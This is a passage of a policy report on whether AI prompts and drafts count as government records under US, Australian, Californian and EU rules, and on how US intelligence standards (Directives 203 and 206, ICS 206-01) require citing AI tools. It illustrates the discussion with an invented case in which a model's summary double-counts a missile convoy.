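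They could even argue that the draft was never a record. Under the regulations, agencies must keep a working file, such as a draft, if it was made available to employees other than its creator for official purposes and contains unique information that helps explain a decision. Only the analyst saw the raft draft, so they could say it fails the first condition. But nothing in the regulation makes every other draft a non-record, and it dates from 2009, when the creator of a draft was a person. If the model created this draft, the analyst was arguably an employee other than its creator, and the draft would meet that condition.

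The condition about evidence of decision-making is the harder obstacle, and the Archives' own examples would not help the investigators much. Drafts can be intermediary if they have no significant changes or annotations and the agency doesn't need them to document its business. An early version is not intermediary if it contains evidence of decision-making, such as comments, that the final record lacks.

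The analyst rewrote paragraphs 1 and 3, so an agency would have a reason to keep the model's versions, which contain wording that appears nowhere in the options paper. Paragraphs 2 and 4 went through unchanged, but the draft still records something the options paper does not show, which is that a model wrote them. One of these two paragraphs contains the double-counted convoy.

The duty to document the formulation of decisions favours keeping the draft, but the law requires only adequate documentation, and an agency could argue that the options paper and the eleven reports are adequate. A guide to working papers from Washington Headquarters Services, a support agency in the Pentagon, says drafts and comments sometimes belong in the official files because agencies may document policy formulation poorly. But it also lists documents used to brief staff on a proposed action among the working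 papers that an official file may not need.

The agency could probably destroy the prompt lawfully if it was a bare request for a summary. If the analyst had asked the model to stress the threat, the prompt would show how the assessment took shape, and item 020 would no longer cover it. Either way, the case for keeping the machine draft is stronger, because the draft is the best evidence of where a figure presented to the National Security Council came from. Destroying it at 07:00 under item 020 would be legally risky, but item 020 rules out early destruction only for records that the agency requires as evidence of decision-making, and the agency usually decides which records those are.

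### Arguments for keeping less and for keeping everything

The Archives bases its test on the wording of the Act, but there is also a practical case for the test. FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* cites an official who said the government had more than 3.4 million AI users in May 2026. If each had 20 exchanges a week, the rate assumed earlier for the Pentagon's portal, they would produce about 3.5 billion exchanges a year. Storing that much text is cheap, but if officials had to spend 30 seconds on one exchange in every hundred, to classify it or prepare it for release, the work would take roughly 295,000 hours a year, or about 150 full-time jobs.

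The test is also consistent with how agencies already handle paper documents. The Archives treats uncirculated rough notes and preliminary drafts as non-records. Axon, an American company that sells report-writing software to police, has made a similar argument. According to the digital-rights group EFF, one of its directors said that an officer using a word processor wouldn't have to save every draft.

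People who want fuller records see prompts as part of the decision. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, argue that agencies shield their decisions from oversight when they fail to record their AI interactions. The Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government’s conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026) compares a chatbot to a human adviser. It argues that the public is entitled to know who helps form policy, and so should also be able to see the prompts, data and programming that determine a chatbot's answers.

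Godbout, a former chief technology officer of the Environmental Protection Agency who now runs an AI consultancy, offers a more technical version in *Navigating the Future of Federal Recordkeeping*. Godbout wants agencies to keep full session logs for chatbots, including the prompt, output, user, time and model version. But Godbout's criteria also depend partly on how an output is used. An output needs preserving when someone relies on it in a decision or a communication, which is close to the Archives' position.

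The dispute over whether agencies must keep drafts is older than AI. Schrag opens *Working Papers as Federal Records* with a plan by President George H. W. Bush's aides to erase the White House's email in January 1993, and calls for new legislation to preserve working papers.

EFF argues that a report-writing tool, unlike a word processor, adds a second author to an officer's report. This is persuasive for decision papers, because an investigator can ask an analyst what a rough note meant but can't question the model in the same way, and rerunning the prompt may produce different text. But it doesn't mean agencies must keep all 3.5 billion exchanges. They could keep the sessions used to prepare decision papers and delete most of the others.

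To do that, an agency has to capture sessions before it knows which ones will matter. The US Army adopted this approach a year before the Archives' memorandum. The Department of the Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection, and Freedom of Information* (2025) orders the owners of its AI systems to retain all user interactions, including prompts and AI-generated content, as official records. A later, milder paragraph has them capture the material as potential records, decide which parts qualify and document their reasons. On either reading, the text is available when someone has to decide whether it is a record. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, told Breaking Defense (2025) that the service had to protect the public's right to know as well as its secrets.

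The policy's distribution list includes the Army's Intelligence and Security Command. If the 02:00 analyst worked there, the prompt and the draft should both have been captured. Elsewhere in intelligence, November 2024 guidance described by The Spokesman-Review asked agencies only to "consider what documentation, if any, is appropriate" when an analyst's prompt was designed to return information about Americans.

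### Australia: everything is a record, but not for equally long

By contrast, the National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* treats all AI content that a government agency creates or receives as a Commonwealth record. The agency then decides how long to keep it based on its value and the risks of the matter.

An agency can discard routine material quickly. For example, staff can discard the AI transcript of a low-level meeting once they have approved the minutes. The agency must keep outputs that support high-value records, concern high-risk or sensitive matters, or inform decisions, if those outputs contributed significantly to the final record or provide evidence of the decision. Such outputs count as major drafts or supporting research.

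Under this guidance, an Australian agency should keep the 02:00 draft because it concerned missiles and informed a decision, and half of it reached the options paper unchanged. It is less clear whether the agency should keep the prompt. The guidance does not generally require agencies to keep prompts, but it recommends considering it when the output is a major draft, particularly if people changed little of it.

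Under the Australian guidance, an agency that needs the prompts as evidence but has no way to save them may have to consider whether AI is suitable for the task at all. The American memorandum has no equivalent. However, a risk-based test depends on someone judging the risk correctly at the time, and a summary that seems routine when it is written may seem important after a war.

### California: keep the first draft

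California's SB 524, a 2025 law on police reports, leaves much less to judgment, partly because of how Axon's Draft One handled drafts. Draft One writes a report from an officer's body-camera audio. The officer edits the text, signs an acknowledgement and copies it into the police department's system. EFF found in July 2025 that the draft then disappeared when the officer closed the window. An Axon product manager said this was "by design", because the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers and prosecutors.

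Draft One's audit log showed whether each officer had requested a draft, signed the acknowledgement or changed the settings, but not what the AI had written. Reports written with the tool could also be hard to find. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required a disclosure at the bottom of each one, so it was able to find more than 3,000 by searching for the product's name.

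The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 524*, imposes several duties when AI writes any part of an official report:

- The report must name every AI program used and state prominently that AI wrote it fully or in part.
- The officer must sign to confirm having reviewed the contents and that the facts are true.
- The agency must keep the first draft, meaning the initial text produced solely by AI, for as long as it keeps the report.
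- For the same period, the agency must keep an audit trail identifying the person who used the AI and any video or audio it drew on.

Supporters of the bill worried about AI errors that look like facts. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025) recounts testimony about a medical AI that described an HIV-positive patient as an intravenous drug user after the patient mentioned pine needles in their yard. If only the finished document survives, a reader can't tell whether a person or a machine made such an inference. The state's public defenders sponsored the bill, and their director, Kate Chatfield, says in the Office of Senator Jesse Arreguín's *Governor Signs Bill Requiring Law Enforcement to Disclose Use of AI* that everyone in the legal system deserves to know who wrote a police report. The police chiefs' association and an organization representing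 officers opposed the bill.

The California Legislature's *SB 524* (2025) notes that amendments narrowed the audit-trail requirements. The final law does not require agencies to keep prompts, model versions or intermediate edits, and covers only tools that draft from recordings or an officer's dictation.

Even so, a similar rule would settle the main question in the 02:00 case. The agency would have to keep the four original paragraphs for as long as it keeps the options paper, and anyone who compared the two would see that the model had counted the convoy twice. The rule would also be simpler to follow, because nobody would have to judge whether the draft was evidence of decision-making. Its main drawback is that it applies equally to trivial and grave reports. That would probably matter little for decision papers, which are far fewer than police reports.

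### The EU: logs without national security

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be built so that they can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Articles 19 and 26, the companies that provide these systems and the organizations that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. These requirements were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

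The logs required by the Act are mainly for spotting risks and monitoring how a system performs. The Act specifies minimum contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Their logs must record the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the Act does not explicitly require the full text of every prompt and output to be saved.

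None of this would apply to the 02:00 system if a European government ran it, because Article 2 excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether a public body or a private company operates it. A tool that a ministry also used for civilian work could fall within the Act, but the logging duties would apply only if that work were on the high-risk list. The list covers areas such as policing, border control and hiring, and does not mention drafting foreign-policy papers.

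## Which rules apply in the White House, and what happens when records are lost?

In the invented 02:00 case, the Federal Records Act covers the agency's copy of the options paper, but not the White House's copy or anything National Security Council staff make from it. If a Council staffer used a model to draft the list of options at 04:00, the Presidential Records Act of 1978 would cover the prompt and the draft, even if the analyst had used the same model. The Council has traditionally borrowed many of its staff from the CIA, the Pentagon and the State Department, so the law that covers a person's records can change when they join or leave the Council.

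### Who decides what the White House keeps

Until the 1970s, presidents treated their official papers as private property. After the Watergate scandal, Congress took control of Richard Nixon's tapes and papers in 1974 to prevent their destruction. Four years later it passed a law giving the United States "complete ownership, possession, and control" of future presidents' records, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping*.

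In *American Historical Association v. Trump* (2026), Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explains that the law covers material, including electronic records, that the President, the Vice President and their staffs create or receive in their official work. It excludes purely private material such as diaries. A staffer's exchange with an AI model about an options paper would seem to be covered, though no court is known to have ruled on such an exchange.

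The President alone controls these records while in office, and can dispose of any that no longer have "administrative, historical, informational, or evidentiary value". The President must first get the written views of the Archivist, who heads the National Archives. If the Archivist thinks Congress may be interested, the Archivist notifies it and the President must wait 60 days, during which Congress could pass a law protecting the records. If it doesn't, the President may destroy them.

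| | Federal Records Act | Presidential Records Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what to destroy? | The agency, under a schedule the Archivist has approved | The President, after hearing from the Archivist |
| Can the Archivist prevent it? | Yes, by refusing to approve the schedule | No, but the Archivist can alert Congress and so delay it by 60 days |
| When can the public request a copy? | At once, though the agency may withhold classified text | Usually five years after the President leaves office, or up to twelve for restricted categories such as national defence |
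| Who must try to recover lost records? | The agency head and, failing that, the Archivist, through the Attorney General | The Act has no equivalent procedure |

President Trump's term ends in January 2029, so the public could not request a Council paper written in 2026 until January 2034, or January 2041 if Trump restricted it. A congressional committee or a later President could see it sooner.

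### When a printout is not a copy

The leading case on electronic records began at the National Security Council. In January 1989, a day before Ronald Reagan left office, the journalist Scott Armstrong and the National Security Archive, a private research group, sued to stop the White House from erasing backup tapes of its email. Investigators had already used such tapes to examine the Iran-Contra affair, in which officials secretly sold arms to Iran and diverted some of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. Two Council officials, Oliver North and John Poindexter, had deleted thousands of messages, but investigators recovered many of them from the backups.

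The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled three times. In 1991 it held that courts could not review how a President manages presidential records, but could review an agency's guidelines for handling federal records. At the time, the Council treated some of its records as agency records, so the case could continue under the second part of the ruling.

In *Armstrong v. Executive Office of the President* (1993), the government argued that staff had orders to print any email that was a record, so the electronic version was only an extra copy kept for convenience, which the law does not count as a record. The appeals court disagreed. A printout might show a nickname or the title of a distribution list, while the computer held the names of the people on the list and the time each received the message. An investigator would need those details to establish who knew what, and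 when. The court held that a printout could replace the electronic record only if it contained all the significant information.

An agency that keeps only the final text of an AI-assisted paper loses the same kind of information. The options paper from the 02:00 case doesn't show which paragraphs the model wrote, or which reports the model received and when. The agency therefore could not treat the stored draft as just an extra copy of the paper, even where the wording is identical.

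The 1993 ruling is less helpful to someone who wants every draft kept. The court assumed that the emails were records, but an agency might argue that a model's draft never became one. The ruling also left agencies free to destroy electronic records under an approved schedule. In 1999 the same court upheld a general schedule that let agencies delete electronic versions after copying them into a proper recordkeeping system. So an agency could still rely on the schedule for intermediary records, subject to that schedule's exception for evidence of decision-making.

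In 1996 the appeals court held, by two votes to one, that the Council was not an agency. The court considered how closely the Council worked with the President, how much authority it had of its own and whether it had a separate structure. The Council had an organized staff, but the President chaired it and the staff had no substantial independent authority. Neither the Federal Records Act nor FOIA has applied to the Council since the decision. The Council therefore no longer has to follow the 1993 ruling on printouts, which arose from its own emails, but the analyst's agency still does.

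### The Presidential Records Act in court

On 1 April 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the Presidential Records Act unconstitutional. By custom, the executive branch treats the office's opinions as binding. The office argued that Congress has no power to regulate a President's papers and that the Act intrudes on the President's independence. The Supreme Court had upheld a law on Nixon's papers in 1977, but the office considered that law narrower and a response to extraordinary circumstances. In 1978 the same office had told Congress that the bill that became the Act raised no substantial separation-of-powers problems.

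The next day the White House Counsel, David Warrington, told staff to keep preserving their work, including emails and documents. They had to keep text messages only if the messages were the sole record of a decision or action, or contained unique information, and Warrington encouraged them to copy any such information into an email or memo. Bates criticised this instruction in his opinion because once someone has written the memo, the text message no longer contains anything unique, so almost no messages would survive. The instruction resembles the argument about printouts that the government lost in 1993. Staff could use the same reasoning to discard a chatbot conversation after copying its conclusions into a memo.

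Historians and watchdog groups sued, and on 20 May Bates issued a preliminary injunction. Bates found that the Act was probably constitutional, because Congress may regulate federal property and may pass laws to make the executive branch accountable and efficient. Bates relied on two constitutional clauses that the Justice Department's opinion had not discussed. Bates also doubted that the Act was a heavy burden, since presidents had complied with it for almost 50 years and the government offered no evidence of what compliance cost.

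The White House had weakened its position in court by rejecting the whole Act. The 1991 ruling bars judges from reviewing how a President manages records under the Act. But the government said it was acting on the President's constitutional authority instead, so Bates held that the ruling did not protect it.

The injunction requires White House staff to comply with the Act and bars them from relying on the Justice Department's opinion. It covers the National Security Council and took effect on 26 May, according to American Oversight's *Judge Grants Emergency Order Blocking Trump Administration From Disregarding Presidential Records Act* (2026). It does not cover the President or the Vice President, because courts generally may not order a President to perform official duties. Staff who receive a record from either must still preserve it. If Trump consulted a chatbot on a personal phone and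 showed nobody the answer, the Act would apply but the injunction would not. The government conceded that its systems would not automatically save records the President makes on a personal device.

The government appealed. Its only argument is that the entire Act is unconstitutional, according to *Watchdogs, Historians Urge Appeals Court to Uphold Order Blocking Trump's Evasion* (2026) by American Oversight, one of the groups suing. At the hearing on 16 October, judges pressed the government's lawyer to name a limit on the President's authority over official papers, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*. Tough questions don't reliably predict a ruling, and NPR's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026) notes that the case could reach the Supreme Court.

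No appeal ruling had been found by early December 2026. The Act therefore remains law, and a court order requires White House staff to follow it. If the government wins the appeal, the records the Council keeps will depend on each President's instructions.

### The Signal chat about Yemen

The biggest recent test of enforcement involved officials covered by different records laws. In March 2025 the national security adviser, Michael Waltz, set up a group on the messaging app Signal to discuss strikes on the Houthis in Yemen. Its members included the Vice President, the defence secretary, the secretary of state, the Director of National Intelligence and the CIA director. Waltz also added Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of *The Atlantic*, apparently by mistake.

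Goldberg reported that Waltz had set some messages to disappear after one week and others after four. Under amendments that Congress passed in 2014, both records laws allow an official to use an unofficial messaging account for government business only if the official copies the message to an official account when sending it or forwards a complete copy within 20 days. A message on a one-week timer would disappear 13 days before that deadline, so an official who waited until the last day could no longer forward it.

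American Oversight sued agency heads under the Federal Records Act the day after Goldberg's first article. It did not sue Waltz, whose messages were presidential records. On 27 March 2025 Judge James Boasberg ordered the agencies to preserve messages sent between 11 and 15 March. By then the shorter timer could already have deleted many of them. A CIA official later told the court that a screenshot from the director's account showed the chat's name and settings but none of the substantive messages.

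In June Boasberg partly granted American Oversight's request. He ordered agency heads to tell the acting Archivist about any Signal messages still at risk of deletion, and the acting Archivist then had to ask the Attorney General for help saving them. Boasberg ordered nothing for messages already deleted, because the group had not shown that a court could bring them back.

The Pentagon's inspector general had the same trouble, because the Pentagon could supply only part of the chat from the phone of the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. The inspector general's report of December 2025 therefore relied on the transcript in *The Atlantic*. That transcript, from a journalist who should not have been in the chat, was the best surviving record of the discussion among the country's most senior security officials.

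### Who can act when records disappear

Under the Federal Records Act, an agency head who learns that someone has unlawfully removed or destroyed records, or is about to, must tell the Archivist and ask the Attorney General to take legal action to recover them. If the agency head fails to act, the Archivist must make the request and notify Congress. The Archivist must rely on the Attorney General to sue. The Attorney General can also prosecute, since wilfully destroying government records is a crime.

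This procedure works badly when senior officials are the ones who lose the records. In the Signal case, the agency heads responsible for reporting the loss had been members of the chat, as had the acting Archivist, Marco Rubio, who was also secretary of state. The next official in the procedure was the Attorney General, a member of the same cabinet.

Private parties have little power to compel officials to preserve or recover records. Under the 1991 *Armstrong* ruling, they cannot sue an official directly for deleting records against an agency's rules. They can ask a court to make the agency head and the Archivist refer the matter to the Attorney General, as Boasberg ordered for the messages still at risk, but they would have great difficulty forcing the Attorney General to sue. The Supreme Court also held in 1980 that FOIA did not oblige the State Department to retrieve transcripts of official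 telephone calls that Henry Kissinger had removed.

Outsiders can do even less about lost presidential records because, as Bates's opinion notes, the Presidential Records Act has no counterpart to the duty to involve the Attorney General. The plaintiffs in 2026 succeeded because they challenged a general policy. They would probably have had no case if the White House had accepted the Act and a staffer had quietly deleted one AI conversation.

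### An AI service on a personal account

The official who drafted the options at 04:00 might have used a personal chatbot account on a personal phone. If the official was a Council staffer, the conversation would probably still be a presidential record, because the Act covers what staff create in their official work, whoever owns the device. If the official worked for the State Department, the prompt would probably be a federal record. The reply's status is less certain, because the National Archives holds that an agency has not necessarily received text that only a vendor holds.

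The 20-day rule may not help in either case. It applies to electronic messages, which both laws define as systems used "for purposes of communicating between individuals". A chatbot is not an individual, so the rule probably doesn't cover a conversation with one unless the official shares it with a colleague. Congress wrote the definition in 2014, when messages that officials sent from personal accounts nearly always went to another person. The general duties to preserve records still apply, but they set no deadline for moving a conversation off a personal account.

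Official systems are unlikely to record the conversation either. The White House's head of information technology told Bates that a database archives text messages sent from work phones, but did not mention personal phones. If the official pasted the list of options into a memo, the government would have the list but not the prompt, so it could not tell whether the official had asked for every reasonable option or only military ones.

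Someone would also have to find out that the conversation took place. Each member of the Signal group had a copy of the chat, at least until the timer ran out, and one of them published it. A conversation with a chatbot normally exists only in the user's account and on the company's servers. Prosecutors or a congressional committee could demand it while the company still has it. An outside group could at most ask a court to order a referral to the Attorney General, and only if the official worked for an agency. Nobody could recover the conversation if the official had deleted it and the company had since purged its copy.

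## How should an intelligence product cite an AI system?

To judge how far to trust a number, the officials at the 06:00 meeting need to see where it came from in the text itself. Records laws may preserve a model's draft for investigators, but those officials will never open that file. American intelligence agencies have had common rules on citing sources since 2007, and those rules have covered AI since December 2024.

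### The Iraq estimate and the analytic standards

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment, which concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles. The estimate's claims about mobile biological laboratories relied heavily on one defector, codenamed Curveball, whose story was false, and policymakers who read the estimate could not see how much depended on him.

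Congress responded in 2004 with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act. The act required the Director of National Intelligence to put someone in charge of ensuring that finished intelligence is timely, objective, independent of politics and based on all available sources (McMahon, *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, 2024). The agencies' shared standards grew out of that requirement and are now in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called Directive 203.

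Three of the directive's nine tradecraft standards bear directly on AI. One requires products to identify the "sources and methodologies" behind their judgments and to describe whatever affects a source's quality. A model that summarizes eleven reports could count as either a source or a methodology, and people disagree about which.

Another standard requires analysts to separate underlying information from assumptions and judgments. In the 02:00 case, the reports describe 10 missile launchers and the model's draft gives 14. The figure of 14 assumes that no two reports describe the same convoy, but it looks like information from the reports. Under Directive 203, products should state an assumption when an argument depends on it. The faulty paragraph would therefore fail the standard even if a person had written it. The lapse is easier to miss when a model writes the paragraph, because the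 analyst didn't add up the launchers.

The standard on uncertainty gives probability words fixed meanings. "Likely" means 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%, so a model that changes one to the other while polishing a draft has changed the estimate. Analysts may state how confident they are in the basis for a judgment, but not in the same sentence as a likelihood. A model could easily break this rule with a professional-sounding sentence such as "We assess with high confidence that an attack is likely."

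### Endnotes under Directive 206

ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (Directive 206) sets out the detailed citation rules. They apply only to types of product that an agency has designated, and an options paper written by policy staff is not one of them. So suppose the analyst's agency issued the four paragraphs as a short product of a designated type, and White House staff then copied them into the options paper.

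The product needs a source reference citation, in the form of a numbered endnote, whenever it cites a source directly or a specific part of its analysis depends on one. A model that only fixed the commas would not need an endnote, but one that supplied the total of 14 arguably would, because Directive 206 defines a source as anything that "comprises, contributes to, affects, or is used to evaluate" the basis for analysis.

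Analysts should also cite the most original source that presents the information in a usable form, so endnotes for individual sightings should point to the raw reports rather than the model's summary of them.

Two other devices help readers weigh the evidence. A source descriptor can note details such as a source's access, its possible bias or the age of its information, and should preferably appear in the main text. A source summary statement assesses all the sources together, including which ones corroborate or contradict each other. ODNI strongly encourages these statements but does not require them. An analyst writing one at 02:00 might have caught the error, because saying that reports four and seven corroborated each other would have required asking whether they described the same convoy.

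The one-year rule in Directive 206, mentioned earlier, also applies when an analyst cites a source that changes, soon disappears or is not in the agency's regular storage. The agency must keep a copy for at least a year. If the product's judgments have a stated period of validity, it must keep the copy for that period or five years, whichever is shorter. The directive's examples include "a chat session transcript". An exchange with a model fits that description, although in 2015 the phrase presumably meant a chat between people.

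This would be a strong reason not to delete the machine draft at 07:00, but the duty begins only when the analyst cites the source. An analyst who used the draft but cited only the eleven reports would have no duty under this rule to keep the draft. An agency could therefore reduce what it has to preserve by disclosing less.

### What Standard 206-01 requires for AI

Under Directive 206, ODNI can issue a supplementary standard for new kinds of source that do not fit the usual endnote. It issued Intelligence Community Standard 206-01 on 2 December 2024. This replaced a 2017 version that, according to Federal News Network, was not public. The 2017 version did not mention AI, according to Pangea Research, which publishes guides for open-source investigators. The new one covers machine learning, computer vision and generative AI.

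An intelligence product must at least cite an AI tool in enough detail for a reader to evaluate what it contributed. Under the checklist in Zubic's *ICS 206–01*, analysts record the tool's name, the model version, relevant parameters, the source of the training data, and performance measures such as precision and recall.

Precision is the share of a tool's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Suppose a computer-vision model searches satellite images of a region that contains 24 launchers. It flags 20 objects, 18 of which are launchers, so its precision is 90% and its recall is 75%. A reader who knew only that the model was "90% accurate" might think the region had about 18 launchers, when it had 24. The confidence threshold matters too, because raising it usually means fewer false alarms and more misses. Precision and recall also apply to a machine-learning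 program that sorts intercepted messages into urgent and routine.

A written summary can get every sighting right and the total wrong, and no single percentage would describe that error. The prompt matters more for generative AI. Mason's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT* reproduces a sample source descriptor from the standard that names an imaginary platform and gives the full prompt, a request for a formal report on Beijing with citations from National Geographic. The sample omits the model version and a list of the sources the model used, so an analyst who followed it literally would leave out much of what an investigator needs.

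In GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*, ODNI adviser Chris Rasmussen says analysts can now cite an AI tool's answers, judgments or scores, and how the tool reached them, "with the right specs underneath them".

It is less clear that the standard covers the 02:00 summary. The standard's full title refers to publicly available information, commercially available information and open-source intelligence, but the eleven reports are classified. Bob Wilkinson, who trains open-source analysts, told Federal News Network that the standard also applies to all-source analysis. That probably means it covers the open-source items in a product that also uses classified ones. The general rules of Directive 206 would still apply to the summary, and the analyst could sensibly add the AI details specified in the newer standard.

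### A specimen for the 02:00 summary

The table gives an invented example of each element of a source reference citation. The portion marking is the classification symbol attached to each part of a document, here "S" for Secret.

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Portion marking | (S) |
| Originator | Agency A, night missile desk, using Model M |
| Unique identifier | A-GEN-0412 |
| Title | Summary of missile unit movements (AI-generated) |
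| Date | The date of the exchange, 02:00 |
| Page | 1 |
| Classification of the information used | Secret |
| Classification of the whole source | Secret |
| Source descriptor | See below |

The descriptor could read:

> (S) Model M, release 3.2, temperature 0.7, wrote this summary from the eleven reports in endnotes 1–11. The search found 14 reports, but the software gave the model only these 11. The prompt specified four paragraphs and a total number of launchers. Agency instructions required the model to mention every reported sighting. No report contains the total of 14 launchers. The model calculated it, assuming that each report describes a different convoy. The analyst has not checked that assumption.

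The last three sentences are the most useful, because an analyst who had to write them would probably have gone back to the reports, found the duplicate and corrected the number.

Few officials will read a descriptor this long, and staff may drop the endnotes when they copy the text into an options paper, so the main text should include the essential warning, for example "about 14 launchers, if no convoy appears in two reports". The technical settings can stay in the endnote, or in the log if the endnote gives the log's identifier.

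### Source, method or co-author?

According to Pangea Research, Standard 206-01 treats AI tools as sources, comparing a model's training data to a human source's access and the model's accuracy rate to the source's reliability. This is useful in practice because a source gets an endnote and a descriptor, and the agency has to keep a copy of a chatbot exchange that an analyst cites.

A model differs from a human source when it has only rearranged other people's evidence. Model M observed no launchers itself, but if its summary appears as endnote 12 after eleven reports, a hurried reader may mistake it for a twelfth report that agrees with the rest. A model's record on a topic may also be a weaker guide to its future reliability than a human source's record, because a small change in the prompt or the documents may change how well the model performs.

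An intelligence product can cite the model as a method to avoid counting it as evidence. Directive 203 already requires products to identify their methodologies, and some academic citation styles, including the American Psychological Association's, list AI tools as software, with the developer as author and a version number. But analysts often describe methods in general terms. A statement like "The agency used a language model to summarize reporting" would be accurate in thousands of products and would not help anyone find a particular summary that contained an error.

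Directive 206 has an optional endnote, the appended reference citation, in which an analyst can note the use of an "analytic technique". By definition, this endnote is for material that does not expressly support a specific part of the analysis, so it is the wrong place to cite a model that supplied the headline number.

People who see the model as a co-author point out that it can influence an analyst before the analyst starts writing. If the 02:00 model had opened with "The movements are consistent with preparation for an attack", the analyst might have read all eleven reports with that in mind, then deleted the sentence. An endnote could not record this influence, because no sentence in the product would depend on the model.

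However, a model cannot be held accountable for what it writes, as an author must be. Duke University Libraries quotes guidance from the Council of Science Editors that makes human authors accountable for everything in a manuscript, including text written with AI. The council recommends treating AI output as personal communication, like a private letter, which authors mention in the text but leave out of the reference list. That makes sense for a journal whose readers cannot retrieve someone else's chatbot session, but an intelligence agency that logs its sessions can cite the log instead.

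None of the three categories works for every use. A workable rule would be to cite the raw reports for facts, cite the model's output for anything that first appeared there, such as a total or a translation, and describe the model's general role as part of the method. The analyst would remain the only author. The endnotes would still not show how the model influenced the analyst's framing of the question, and an investigator would have to look for that in the log.

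### How one error can look like three confirmations

Circular sourcing occurs when a claim returns to an analyst by another route and looks like independent support. Suppose Agency A issues its product with the total of 14 launchers on Monday. On Tuesday, Agency B's model retrieves that product and some of the raw reports, and drafts a paper that also gives 14. On Wednesday, Agency C's model reads both papers and writes that two agencies have separately counted 14 launchers, although both totals come from the same faulty addition.

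The effect on a reader's confidence can be large. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a country has moved its missiles, then receives a report that is three times as likely to appear if the missiles have moved as if they have not. The probability rises to 75%. Three independent reports of the same strength would raise it to about 96%. If the second and third reports only repeat the first, the probability should stay at 75%. A reader who mistakes them for independent reports would move from "likely" to "almost certain", in the vocabulary of Directive 203, without any new evidence.

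The rule about citing the most original source should prevent this, because Agency B's analyst should trace the total to the raw reports and find that none of them contains it. But a model that has read everything at once may take the total from Agency A's product and attach endnotes for the raw reports, which would make its citations look better than an honest analyst's.

Standard 206-01 has a rule for a similar problem with commercial data. According to Pangea Research, when a provider has repackaged someone else's information, the citation should identify who created the original, where it is hosted and what the provider changed. If agencies applied that rule to AI-written products, Agency C's analyst could see that both papers depended on output A-GEN-0412.

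### Do a model's own citations support its claims?

Many AI tools attach references to their answers, but tests published in 2025 found frequent errors in these references. Wu and colleagues, writing in *Nature Communications*, put 800 medical questions to seven models and checked whether the sources they cited supported their statements. Even for GPT-4o with web search, the cited sources did not support about 30% of statements, and nearly half of the answers were not fully supported.

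The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists in 18 countries examine more than 3,000 answers that four AI assistants gave to questions about the news. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of the answers.

Those models are now old, and both tests let the tools search the open web. A model confined to eleven reports has fewer chances to cite something irrelevant, so these error rates should not be applied to the 02:00 case. Even much lower rates would matter. If 2% of endnotes were wrong and errors were independent, a product with 40 endnotes would have a 55% chance of containing at least one error.

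A correct reference can also mislead. Reports four and seven each support the existence of a convoy, so a checker that compared each sentence with its endnote might approve both sentences without noticing that they describe the same convoy.

Testing a model against the analytic standards themselves requires more than checking endnotes. McMahon worked out criteria for an experiment on two of the nine standards, those on separating evidence from judgment and on considering alternatives. Under these criteria, an AI tool would have to:

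- link its findings to documents that the analyst can open
- mark wording taken directly from a source
- separate facts from its interpretation of them, and give a basis for the interpretation
- revise its conclusions when new information contradicts them
- offer a plausible alternative and explain why it is less persuasive

McMahon illustrates this with a surveillance report on a suspected spy who ran traffic lights and drove the wrong way down a one-way street. A tool that reported only that the suspect drove "evasively" would fail, because that word is an interpretation. The tool should report what the team saw and then, if asked, cite a source that links such driving to counter-surveillance. If a later report showed that someone else was driving, the tool would have to change its conclusion. The 02:00 draft would fail the test on separating facts from interpretation, because it presented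 its total as a fact.

The CIA's planned AI coworkers could probably do well at checking drafts against some of the analytic standards, for example by flagging a judgment with no endnote or a sentence that mixes confidence and likelihood. But a draft could pass all those checks and still contain a factual error, such as the wrong number of launchers.

### Can analysts vouch for AI they cannot see?

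McMahon, a senior analyst in the US government, wrote the 2024 paper during a fellowship at Harvard. It argues for amending Directive 203, which does not explicitly address the role of technology in analysis, to make clear who owns an analysis prepared with AI. McMahon argues that the human analyst must remain responsible for the assessment and accountable to decision-makers. The paper also calls for AI training across the intelligence community and for tools that can explain their results, since an analyst can hardly defend a conclusion without knowing how the tool reached it.

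An agency could put this into practice by having analysts attest to how they used AI, but analysts can only vouch for uses they know about. The 02:00 analyst knows that a model wrote the summary, but may not know that another model ranked the search results, that software translated report four, or that the office that issued report nine drafted it with a chatbot. As agencies build AI into all their analytic platforms, analysts may have trouble telling AI from ordinary software.

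Analysts may not know whether AI helped produce the material they use, so a signed statement that "no other AI was used" would be worth little. It would be more credible for the analyst to list the AI tools they knowingly used and confirm that they had checked the output against the cited reports. Software would have to record any other AI use, by attaching a note to each translation, search result or report that AI helped produce and keeping it attached when someone reuses the material.

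A 2026 article in the CIA's journal recommends that analysts separate AI contributions from human ones. This goes further than McMahon's insistence on responsibility, because readers would see what the model did as well as who answers for it. But when an analyst has revised a machine-drafted paragraph three times, nobody can cleanly divide it into human and AI parts, so citing the model's stored output is easier than dividing up the final text.

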